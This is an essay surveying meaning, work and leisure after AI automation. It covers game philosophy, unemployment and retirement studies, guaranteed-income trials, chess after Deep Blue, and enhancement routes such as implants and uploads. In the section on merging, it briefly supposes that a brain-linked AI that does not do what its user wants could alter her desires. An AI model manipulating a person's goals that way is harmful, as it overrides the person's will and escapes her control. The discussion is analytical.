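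Suits took seriously the objection that a game nobody needs is trivial. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people who decide that their lives are worthless if they are only games. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-made ones, and that solved problems still need solving. In *Games and the Good* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka replied that doing something difficult has value in itself, even when its goal has none. A brilliant chess win, for example, is admirable even though nobody needed the checkmate. Hurka's argument leaves room for achievement, but a world that offers only chess still seems to have less to achieve, because a surgeon's success is difficult and also saves somebody.

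Chess offers some evidence that people stay interested in a game after machines surpass them. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* reports that more people play now than ever before, and that the website Chess.com has passed 150 million members. Professional play has changed, however. Burke (2026), in *What if Everything Goes Right?*, argues that it has largely become the art of imitating a machine, because top players must study computer moves. The membership figures show that people can still enjoy a hobby when machines are better at it, but most of those players also have jobs, studies or families that need them, so the figures cannot show that hobbies are enough for a life.

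*Book Review* also questions whether sport would survive much better science. If scientists knew exactly how much each person could lift after two years of perfect training, a weightlifting contest would mostly show who had missed training. If competitors could buy their bodies, the richest would win. Rules requiring standard bodies and forbidding predictions could solve part of this problem. For people who want real danger, Bostrom briefly suggests zones without the usual protections, where a climber who falls may die. *Book Review* asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse and changes her mind. Letting her die seems cruel, but a guaranteed rescue would remove the risk she came for.

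The philosopher John Danaher built on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks people should welcome the end of paid work because so many jobs are bad for the people who do them. He is more worried about automation outside work. If machines also do science, solve moral problems and run public life, what people do will have little connection to what happens in the world. He compares two responses to this problem.

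In Danaher's cyborg utopia, people join themselves to technology so that they can keep up with machines and go on solving real problems. This is attractive because it preserves the achievements people already admire. But Danaher cautions that the technology may be a long way off and could leave people dependent on whoever makes and maintains the implants. It might also bring back the competition for jobs that automation was supposed to end, as workers upgraded themselves to beat one another.

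Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people leave the practical running of the world to machines and devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits. These activities are virtual in the sense that participants know little depends on them, so a village chess club would qualify and no headset is required. Danaher argues that much of value remains real, including skill, friendship and good character. Someone who loses graciously is really gracious, unlike the occupant of Nozick's tank, who only seems to be. People could also move between many small worlds with different rules, an idea Danaher takes from Nozick's picture of utopia as a framework within which people try out different communities.

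Danaher's case is strongest if enhanced people would fail to keep up with machines anyway, because they would then accept the drawbacks of becoming cyborgs for little benefit. It is weakest on power, since skill at games may not prepare people to take back control from the machines that run the world. Much therefore depends on whether those machines can be trusted, which Danaher's comparison of the two ways of life does not settle.

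### Freeloading, boredom and changing values

Some critics think a life of leisure would be wrong even if it were enjoyable. *Nick Bostrom's AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me*, an essay on the Substack The AI Philosopher, responds to Bostrom's suggestion that children and healthy retired people already live well without working. Its author recalls his student fraternity, where thirty new members shared the washing-up and turned on anyone who shirked. He points out that children can play because adults do the work, and that the children will one day take their turn.

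The fairness part of this objection weakens under full automation. A student who skips the washing-up leaves more plates for the others, but if a machine washes them all, he burdens nobody. The complaint would return if the machines had interests of their own, and Bostrom counts the treatment of digital minds among the problems people must solve before they reach any such utopia. The essay also suggests that people grow by providing value to others. If so, the freeloader harms himself even when he burdens nobody else. Ana's wedding speech partly answers this, because she gives Ben something he wants and could not get from a machine.

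Boredom is an older worry, and very long lives would make it worse. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, and finally refuses another dose and dies. Williams argues that people need "categorical desires", which give them a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a novel can be such a desire, whereas wanting lunch usually matters only if one will be alive to eat it. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually exhaust everything that can engage it. If her character keeps changing, the person who survives may care about nothing that Elina cared about, so Elina has little reason to look forward to that person's life.

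One reply is that some pleasures don't run out. *Book Review* quotes Bostrom on the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, which he thinks may be no worse than one drunk a century earlier. This shows that a long life need not be unpleasant, but tea is a poor example of a categorical desire. A better reply is that a sixty-year-old has few of the aims she had at ten, yet most children do not regard growing up as a kind of death. If change is gradual and each stage makes sense to the one before, Williams's second possibility looks much less bleak. People could also alter their minds to stop feeling bored, although Williams could ask whether they would then simply be replacing themselves more quickly.

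*The AI singularity … then what?*, a newsletter essay, rejects the premise that paradise would be dull. It cites a scene from the film *Adaptation* in which a screenwriting teacher angrily lists the murders, hunger, loves, betrayals and sacrifices that happen every day. A solved world would have no murder or hunger, but people could still fall in love with the wrong person. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, a forum post, points out that if boredom did set in, even a small loss in each life would add up to a vast one across the number of people who could live in the far future.

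The economist Robin Hanson doubts that Bostrom has asked the right question. He thinks people like us would be unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control for long in a world of far more capable beings, and he would rather know what those beings would do. He also thinks Bostrom's list of values reflects those of academics in rich Western countries today. Many people in the past would have asked about honour, conquest or having many descendants, which Bostrom says little about. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* adds that any humans who lived to see such a world would want to change, so most of its population would be other kinds of beings.

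Hanson is probably right that values will change, which makes Bostrom's details unreliable as predictions. This change matters less to the people who would live through the transition, because they would start with the values they already had. They would have to use those values to make choices, some of which could be hard to reverse. Bostrom says he wrote the book partly for whoever ends up deliberating about those choices.

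### Whether work gave people meaning in the first place

In all these arguments, the end of useful effort is a serious loss, and some writers think the public already feels it. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, discusses a poll in which Americans appeared more hostile to new data centres than to new nuclear power plants. Opponents mostly mention water and electricity, but Teslo thinks fears about AI are really about losing agency and purpose, which medical breakthroughs would not restore.

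The writer David Chapman (2026) is much less worried in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*. He uses "eucatastrophe", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn that averts disaster, to describe a future in which superintelligence goes surprisingly well. He argues that only a minority find work meaningful. Many others find it tiresome and enjoy only the company, which he thinks people could recreate without the tedium in an improved version of village life. Chapman also rejects the fear that people would have nothing left to hope for. He argues that hope often distracts people from the meaning in front of them, and that particular meanings fade and give way to new ones all the time.

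Survey evidence only partly supports Chapman. *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019), by the economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent, draws on answers from about 100,000 workers in 47 countries. About 8 per cent thought their jobs were useless to society and another 17 per cent had doubts, so roughly three-quarters believed their work was useful. A useful job can still be tedious, so this doesn't refute Chapman. But a bus driver who is bored by driving may still value having work that people need, which he would not have in a village with good company and nothing that needed doing.

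The Catholic Church has traditionally given work a much larger place in human life than Chapman does. Pope Leo XIV continued that tradition in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. John Paul II gave the tradition's fullest account of dignity and work in *Laborem Exercens* (1981). He held that work gets its dignity from the person who does it rather than from what it produces, and that people become more fully human by working. In *Laudato Si'* (2015), Francis called work part of the meaning of life and warned against using technology to replace more and more of it.

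On this account, a baker loses no dignity when a machine bakes better bread, because her dignity never depended on her output. She would still lose something if she stopped baking, since work is one of the ways people develop. The tradition can therefore accept machines that outperform people more easily than it can accept people with nothing to do. It also counts many unpaid activities as work, including study and care within the family. The hard case is a baker who carries on when nobody needs her bread. Suits would say that she is playing a game. A follower of John Paul II could reply that she is still working if she bakes for her neighbours and they are glad that she made the bread. Chapman's village would presumably have room for her too, but he would not expect everyone else to miss their jobs. The lives of people who have already gone without jobs offer some evidence on whether they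 would.

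## How people have lived without needing to work

Nobody has lived in a society that had no use for human labour. The closest cases are people who lost their jobs, retired, won a lottery or received regular cash payments in an experiment. All of them lived among people who still worked, which distorts the evidence in both directions. An unemployed man may feel ashamed mainly because his neighbours have jobs, so he might suffer less if nobody had one. A pensioner may be content partly because she feels she has earned her rest and because her daughter needs a babysitter while she works. Neither reason would apply to somebody born after labour became obsolete.

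### A village without its factory

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles southeast of Vienna, depended on a single textile factory, which closed in 1929. Two years later a team of psychologists went to see how people were living. By then only one family in five had anyone in regular work, and incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages. The team collected life histories, meal records and time sheets, and handed out clothes, which gave them a reason to visit people at home.

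The villagers read less, even though they had far more time for it. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel report in *Marienthal*, first published in German in 1933, that loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had gained books and dropped its borrowing charge. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60 per cent, despite a special rate for the unemployed. A lighter paper with the same politics cost them more than twice as much but lost only 27 per cent of its subscribers, so lack of money can't explain the difference. The village park also grew wild, although almost everyone had time to look after it.

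Men lost track of time. From behind a window, the researchers counted how often each of a hundred people stopped while walking down the main street. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with a sixth of the women. One man wrote on his time sheet that he spent the hour from five to six going home, a distance of about 300 yards. For part of his morning, he wrote "in the meantime midday comes around".

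Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had households to run, and their days kept a routine. Since husbands and wives were equally poor, the difference suggests that necessary tasks protect people from this kind of drift. Yet many women wanted their factory jobs back, even those who remembered doing housework half the night after a shift. They said they missed getting out of the house and seeing people, as well as the money.

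The researchers classed 23 per cent of families as unbroken, 70 per cent as resigned and 7 per cent as broken. Resigned families kept their homes and children in good order but had stopped making plans. Broken families had fallen into despair or apathy. These percentages are approximate, because the researchers had detailed records for only about a hundred of the neediest families and estimated the rest from general acquaintance. Sixty people had emigrated, most of them under forty, so the village had probably lost some of its most energetic residents.

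Poverty clearly did some of the damage. Unbroken families averaged about 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, and broken families had between 19 and 25. The researchers' politics may also have influenced what they counted as damage. According to Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, they shared the Austrian Marxists' hope of forming a model working class, which would make them quick to see a loss when people stopped reading the party newspaper. But their finding that unemployment made workers passive instead of radical went against their hopes, which makes their account more believable.

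### What a job provides besides pay

Jahoda later tried to explain what the factory had given people apart from wages. She named five benefits of employment and called them latent, because jobs provide them without being designed to. She thought hobbies, religion and volunteering could supply some of these benefits, but rarely enough of them.

Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) tested her theory in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* by combining 106 studies published between 1980 and 2019, mostly from Australia, North America and Europe. The table shows how far unemployed and retired people fell short of employed people on each benefit, in standard deviations. By the usual convention, a gap of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The last column shows how strongly each benefit predicted mental health when the others were held constant.

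| Benefit | What it means | Gap for unemployed people | Gap for retired people | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Enough money to live on | 0.73 | No clear gap | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | Feeling useful to other people | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | A shape to the day and week | 0.59 | No clear gap | 0.15 |
| Status | Respect from other people | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
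| Social contact | Regular company outside the family | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | Outside goals that keep a person busy | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Averaged across the five latent benefits, retired people were about as deprived as unemployed people. But they were most deprived of company and activity, which had the weakest links with mental health. They had kept nearly all their status and showed no clear lack of money or daily structure. On these figures, retirement should be much easier to bear than unemployment. The comparison is rough because few of the studies included retired people, and because age and illness also reduce how much people go out.

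The six benefits together explained 19 per cent of the variation in mental health, which is respectable for this kind of research but leaves most of it to other causes. Some of the link may also run the other way, since depression can make people lose their jobs and feel useless.

Homemakers are the hardest group for Jahoda's theory to explain, because they did not differ significantly from employed people on any of the benefits. Students were only slightly worse off. Paul and colleagues suggest that both groups get these benefits through their ties to employment, because many homemakers are on leave from a job and students are preparing for one. This is plausible for a mother who is about to return to her job, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since nearly everyone in a working society has some connection with a job. A simpler explanation is that raising children and doing coursework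 place demands on people much as jobs do, which would also fit the women of Marienthal.

### Poverty and stigma against lack of structure

Comparing retired people directly with workers is misleading, because people in poor health tend to retire early. The economists Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov dealt with this problem in *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* (2018) by using the rules that decide when Americans qualify for pensions, which prompt people to retire whatever their health. They found that retirement improved life satisfaction and mental health. This is good evidence that people can do well without a job, at least if they are older, have a pension and live in a society that approves of retirement.

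That approval seems to matter a lot. In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans as they retired. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied with their lives as before. People who retired from unemployment became clearly more satisfied, although their days had hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to look for work. If so, making human labour obsolete might relieve everyone of that expectation.

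Another experiment suggests that removing poverty and stigma would not be enough. Hussam and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They gave some paid work, others the same amount of money without work, and the rest neither. Work improved psychological wellbeing much more than money alone, and 66 per cent of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Few refugees in the camps can work lawfully, so being out of work is common there and presumably carries less shame than it did for the unemployed Germans.

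Unlike comfortable pensioners, the refugees had lost their homes and could not easily leave the camps, which gave them extra reasons to welcome almost any occupation. Even so, this is the best evidence that having nothing to do can make people suffer, separately from any lack of money. It also comes closer than the retirement studies to describing a place where hardly anyone has a job.

Marienthal was later the site of a reverse experiment. From October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes the old factory village. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly divided the 62 initial participants into two groups, and one started four months after the other. While the second group waited, the first reported large gains in income, security and all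 five of Jahoda's latent benefits. Comparisons with similar people in other towns suggest that most of the gains lasted for years. Nobody who was offered a job after the initial training turned it down.

The participants gained wages, respect and a timetable together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped most. It does show that the losses Jahoda described are reversible. Many of the jobs were in a social enterprise set up for the purpose, which carried out projects for the municipality, so a job can do people good even if it doesn't arise from market demand. The experiment doesn't show whether such jobs would still help if everyone knew that a machine could do the same work better and faster.

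### What people do when they come into money

Lottery winners can afford to work less. Since chance decides who wins, researchers can compare winners with other players and be fairly sure that the money caused any difference. Cesarini and colleagues did this for Sweden in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017). They found that most winners kept working, and that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize. Someone who won a million kronor would earn about 11,000 kronor less a year.

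Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. The mental health index covered anxiety, sleep and whether people felt important, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. So money seems to have improved how people judged their lives more than how they felt day to day. But because most winners kept their jobs, the study mainly shows that wealth and work go well together, and it provides little evidence about wealth without work.

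*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest American test of regular payments, which gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income adults and $50 a month to 2,000 others. The larger payment raised average household income by about 40 per cent. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. According to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, 58 per cent had jobs and 57 per cent were parents.

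People who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the others, and their partners cut back by about as much. The share in the labour market fell by 3.9 percentage points. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less. Time diaries that participants kept on a phone app showed that most of the freed time went into leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in the time people spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Wellbeing rose in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group.

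These results support only limited conclusions. Resting for an extra hour or two a day doesn't mean someone is wasting their life, and a young parent with a low-paid job may need it. The payments were also due to stop after three years, so giving up work would have been reckless. The time limit may help explain why wellbeing faded here but life satisfaction lasted among the Swedish winners, who could keep their money, though the two studies also surveyed different groups and asked different questions.

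Smaller American trials have had mixed results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review published by the American Enterprise Institute, found an average rise of 0.8 percentage points in employment across 30 randomised trials. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) claims that cash strengthens employment, but the group campaigns for such payments, and its report mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. None of these results suggests that people stop work in large numbers when they receive a modest income. However, the recipients were all free to keep earning, which would not be possible if AI made human labour obsolete.

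### Chess after Deep Blue

People still play chess, although machines have been better at it for almost three decades. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. In *Chess Is Booming! And Our Servers Are Struggling* (2023), the website Chess.com reported that more than 10 million members were active in a single day for the first time in January 2023. Daily activity is better evidence than the site's much larger membership total, which includes people who signed up once and never came back.

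The site bans players from using a computer to choose their moves. Anyone with a phone could get help from a program that plays better than they do, but nearly everyone agrees not to, much as one would expect from Suits's definition of a game.

The chess boom was partly due to the pandemic and a popular television series, *The Queen's Gambit*, so it does not show that machines made chess more attractive. Chess was also already a game. Ordinary players never had a practical reason to play, and they knew that thousands of people could beat them, so Deep Blue changed little for them. Skills that people learned because they were useful have fared differently. For example, hardly anyone took up long division as a hobby after pocket calculators arrived.

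Being surpassed by machines changes more for the people at the very top of a field. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be an opponent he could not defeat. Other professionals kept playing. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals and found that their decisions improved after such programs appeared. Lee's reaction may be a better guide to how people would respond if their sense of purpose depends on being the best or on doing something nobody else can do, as a leading scientist's might.

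### Why the fifteen-hour week never came

Keynes was roughly right about income but wrong about hours. Output per person in Britain and the United States is now more than four times its 1930 level, within the range he forecast. The average American worker put in about 2,300 hours in 1929 and about 1,800 in 2023, according to historical estimates and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Averaged over the whole year, that is a fall from 44 hours a week to about 35. Germans work around 1,340 hours a year, or 26 a week, which is still well above the 780 hours a year of Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

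The unequal sharing of productivity gains can't be the whole explanation, because many well-paid people could live as their grandparents did on a few hours' work a day and choose not to. Some of them want things that did not exist in 1930, such as modern medicine and affordable air travel. Others compete for things that cannot become plentiful, like a house near a good school. Keynes admitted that such relative needs might never be satisfied. Higher wages also make time off more expensive, because a lawyer who takes Friday off gives up far more pay than her grandfather did. And if Jahoda was right, people would want some of what a job provides even if they had enough money.

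The American cash trial allows a crude estimate of how much less people work as they get richer. In the trial, a 40 per cent rise in household income cut working hours by 5 or 6 per cent. If every further rise of 40 per cent had the same effect, a fourfold increase in income would cut hours by about a fifth and an eightfold increase by about 30 per cent, reducing a 48-hour week to between 34 and 38 hours. Extending a three-year experiment over a century is unreliable, but the result is much closer to what happened than Keynes's prediction was.

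Weekly working hours also don't show that people now start work later and spend longer in retirement. In *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009), the economists Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis counted schooling, housework and commuting as well as paid work, and found that the average American gained only four or five hours of leisure a week over the century. On that measure, Americans became much richer but took only a small part of their gains as free time.

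Keynes expected people to choose leisure once they could afford it, but they mostly chose to earn more. They could do so only because another hour of work still paid for something worth having. A bookkeeper competing with a machine that costs 50 cents an hour would have much less reason to work late, however badly she wanted a house near a good school.

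## Human enhancement and posthuman futures

Enhancement could let the bookkeeper compete with the 50-cent machine by raising her own abilities to match it. Its advocates, often called transhumanists, defend it in two ways. Some argue that greater abilities would make people's lives better whatever machines can do. Others argue that people must merge with AI or fall hopelessly behind it. The second defence depends on far more powerful technology than the first, and none of the four main routes to enhancement is close to providing it.

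In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) counts someone as posthuman if they go far beyond the human maximum in at least one of three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, or feeling. A man with an ordinary mind who was still fit at 170 would qualify.

### Genes and drugs

Parents can already choose among embryos using a score that a fertility clinic calculates by adding up thousands of small genetic effects in each embryo's DNA. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that implanting the top scorer of about ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better predictors would increase the gain, and selection could in theory be repeated over many generations of embryos in a laboratory. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that ten rounds of selection might add as much as 130 points, but nobody can yet do this with human cells.

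Gene editing works best when a single gene causes a condition. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disease by correcting one faulty letter in his DNA. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so editing genes to raise it would require a great many changes, all made without causing harm.

Drugs work faster but have small effects. A 2020 meta-analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved healthy adults' performance on mental tests by about 0.2 standard deviations, and modafinil by about 0.1. Genetic changes might eventually do much more, but a child conceived in 2026 won't start work until the 2040s, and AI will probably have replaced human workers by then.

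### Longer lives

Researchers who study ageing hope to slow it or repair the damage it does. If a woman's yearly risk of death stayed at one in a thousand, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, she would live for a thousand years on average.

Most results on life extension so far are in animals. In 2025, a team from the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that combining two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, lengthened the lives of mice by about 30 per cent. Nobody has shown that any drug does the same for people. A gain of that size would extend an 80-year human life to 104 years, well short of the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

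A longer life would also do nothing to help the bookkeeper compete. She would simply need an income for longer.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a machine. The best-known example comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its first recipient was Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex in January 2024. When he tries to move his hand, software recognises the pattern of activity and moves a cursor.

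Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when American regulators allowed it to begin a larger trial of the kind that can lead to approval. The implant is still experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). According to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an able-bodied person using a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits per second, and one participant exceeded 10 bits per second in his first week with the implant. Ten bits per second is equivalent to choosing one of 1,024 squares every second. Some participants have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. University teams using other implants had already decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words per minute in 2023, about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

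Brain implants are improving. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that software trained on one participant's brain, with 99 per cent of it unchanged, worked better for another participant than his existing decoder. But these devices restore abilities that illness or injury took away. They let Arbaugh use a computer roughly as other people do, while a merger would have to raise somebody's thinking above the normal human level.

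### Uploads

To make an upload, researchers would record a living person's brain activity, map the brain's wiring after death, and use both to build a working model, which they would connect to a real or virtual body. Present mapping methods destroy the preserved brain by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only needs to match its outputs. Uploading requires an emulation. A simulation, such as a chatbot trained on a woman's diary, might imitate her style very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions. An emulation would remember the holiday or know that it had forgotten.

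The table shows how far researchers have got. Most figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the fly's neuron count comes from *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete wiring map | Largest recording of live activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | Over 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
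| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples, from patients |

Recent projects mapping zebrafish brains cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Storing the images would take at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Both figures should fall as methods improve.

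A wiring map is also not enough to emulate a brain. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that it shows how many connections run between two neurons but not exactly how strong they are, how long signals take or how each neuron behaves. He was responding to a wave of online demonstrations in which fly brains seemed to play video games. In most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, much of the performance came from extra training, and he concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems had claimed in March 2026 to have put an emulated fly brain into a virtual body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the new part, which connected the brain to the body.

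Computing power may be a smaller obstacle to copying a person's mind than mapping that person's brain. In *CerebroSim* (September 2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They inferred the wiring from brain scans too coarse to show individual synapses, so the simulation matches a human brain in size but contains no one's memories. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) suggests that a working digital twin of the human brain might be about twenty years away. That twin would model how human brains function in general, and copying a particular person, with their memories, would be harder.

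### Enhancement as a good in itself

In his case for becoming posthuman, Bostrom asks only whether a posthuman life could be better than a human one, and whether it could be better for someone who starts out human. He sets aside cost, safety and social effects, and his case does not depend on competition with machines.

He begins by observing that people already spend heavily on medicine to stay healthy and on education to think better. In a study he cites, 41 per cent of hospital patients aged 80 to 98 would not give up any of their remaining time for better health. Those who have the most of a capacity also seem to want more of it. A gifted musician, for example, is usually at least as keen to improve as a poor one. If each improvement up to the present human limit is worth having, it would be a strange coincidence for the next one to be worthless.

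Bostrom also argues that posthumans could live in many more ways than people can, so it would be surprising if people had already found all the best ones. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until someone climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. The tribe would not know what was in all that land, but would have good reason to think it holds something valuable.

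The first argument is fairly convincing for modest changes, though Bostrom acknowledges that gifted musicians may practise hard because they already loved music. The second gives people a reason to explore but not to hurry, since Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. Neither argument requires people to outperform machines. A woman who could hear far more in a Bach fugue would benefit even if an AI heard more still.

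### Merging to keep up with AI

The other argument for enhancement is more urgent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that people will have merged with them by 2045. Musk has warned that people could become something like house cats to AI, and founded Neuralink partly to prevent this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 essay that a merger was probably the best outcome available, because two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. They do not all make the same argument, but the general case has four premises:

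1. AI will become far more capable than unaltered people.
2. People who fall far behind will lose their income, influence or safety.
3. A person joined to an AI can keep up with an AI that has no person attached.
4. The joined being is still that person.

Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* disputes the first premise. It says Kurzweil assumes that language models can develop into general intelligence, that a new technology will always take over when an old one stops improving, and that intelligence is computable. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the event he predicts could come later than he expects or never happen. People would then have much less need to merge with AI, so the argument for merging matters most if the first premise is true.

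The second premise is partly true. Wages could collapse, but someone with enough capital or a secure public income would not need to merge to live well. Their influence and safety would be harder to guarantee.

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose the bookkeeper has an implant that connects her to an AI able to do the work of a hundred people. If one person's work is worth 50 cents an hour, the AI's is worth $50. She adds one more person's work, so together they can charge $50.50. But if she rents the AI, its owner will want $50, because another customer would pay that. She keeps 50 cents, which she could have earned without the implant. And if the AI spends even 1 per cent of its time waiting for her, the delay costs as much as she contributes. She would be much better off if she owned the AI, but then she would earn the $50 with or without the implant.

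Evidence from ordinary human-AI teams supports this. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from 106 experiments and found that teams tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Similarly, human-computer chess teams could beat computers alone in the 2000s, but the human partner had less and less to add as programs improved.

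Musk would reply that these teams communicate too slowly through keyboards and screens, and that a direct connection would fix this. A faster connection would reduce delays, but it might help less than he hopes because the brain itself seems to be slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing, talking or playing a video game. Neuralink's best users already communicate at about that rate. Some inner thought may be faster than anything people can express, but nobody has shown that a faster connection would let them express it.

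Replacing more and more of the brain with faster hardware could remove this limit, but that would make the third premise more plausible and the fourth less so. If machinery does 99.9 per cent of the thinking, the merged being may keep up, but mainly because it is nearly all machine.

The human part might instead contribute purposes, with the bookkeeper deciding what was worth doing and the AI working out how to do it. This is a much better defence of merging, but it is about controlling the AI. An AI that reliably did what she wanted could take instructions by voice, and one that didn't would be more dangerous with access to her neurons, because it might change what she wanted. Altman's hope of avoiding conflict has the same problem, since being joined to an AI does not guarantee sharing its goals. Merging may still make someone's life richer, as Bostrom's first argument suggests, but it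 does not by itself keep her from being obsolete.

### When minds can be copied

An upload seems to avoid the slowness of the brain, because it could run faster on a faster computer. But it could also be copied. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what would follow if uploads, which he calls ems, arrived before other forms of human-level AI.

Suppose 1,000 tax lawyers each earn $100 an hour, and the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers doubles. One of them, Ruth, uploads herself. Running her on a computer costs $5 an hour, so the first copy makes a profit of nearly $95 an hour. Copying stays profitable until there are 20,000 lawyers and the wage has fallen to $5. If hardware later falls to $1 an hour, copying resumes until there are 100,000 lawyers earning $1. Clients get far more legal advice for the same total bill of $100,000 an hour, but lawyers with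 bodies can no longer live on their pay.

Competition is harsher because copies who rest less can charge less. A copy that runs all week costs $840 in computing. To cover that, she must charge $21 an hour if she works 40 hours, but only $7.50 if she works 16 hours a day, seven days a week. A copy who exists only while she works can charge $5. Hanson expects many ems to be short-lived copies of this kind, which he calls spurs, who would do one task and then end or retire to a much slower life. He also expects most ems to descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and thinks they might be reasonably content, since employers would choose those who liked working.

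So uploading could create digital copies of Ruth that do her job more cheaply than she can. Laws could prevent this by limiting copies or setting a minimum wage for them, but any country without such laws would have a strong cost advantage. Owners of land and computers would do very well, as they would under other kinds of automation.

Hanson's prediction that brain emulation will arrive before human-level AI now looks doubtful, because AI has advanced much faster. By the time anyone can upload a lawyer, an AI may give better legal advice for less than $5. Uploads would then have no jobs to compete for, like a human bookkeeper whose work AI has taken over.

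### Whether the same person survives

Ruth also has to decide whether the upload would be her. Bostrom thinks people can remain themselves through very large changes, most clearly if the changes are gradual, freely chosen and mostly additions. Ruth would also still be able to use her old abilities, and she would keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. The change would also make sense as part of her life story. Bostrom compares this kind of change to growing up, a comparison that also eases Williams's worry about very long lives.

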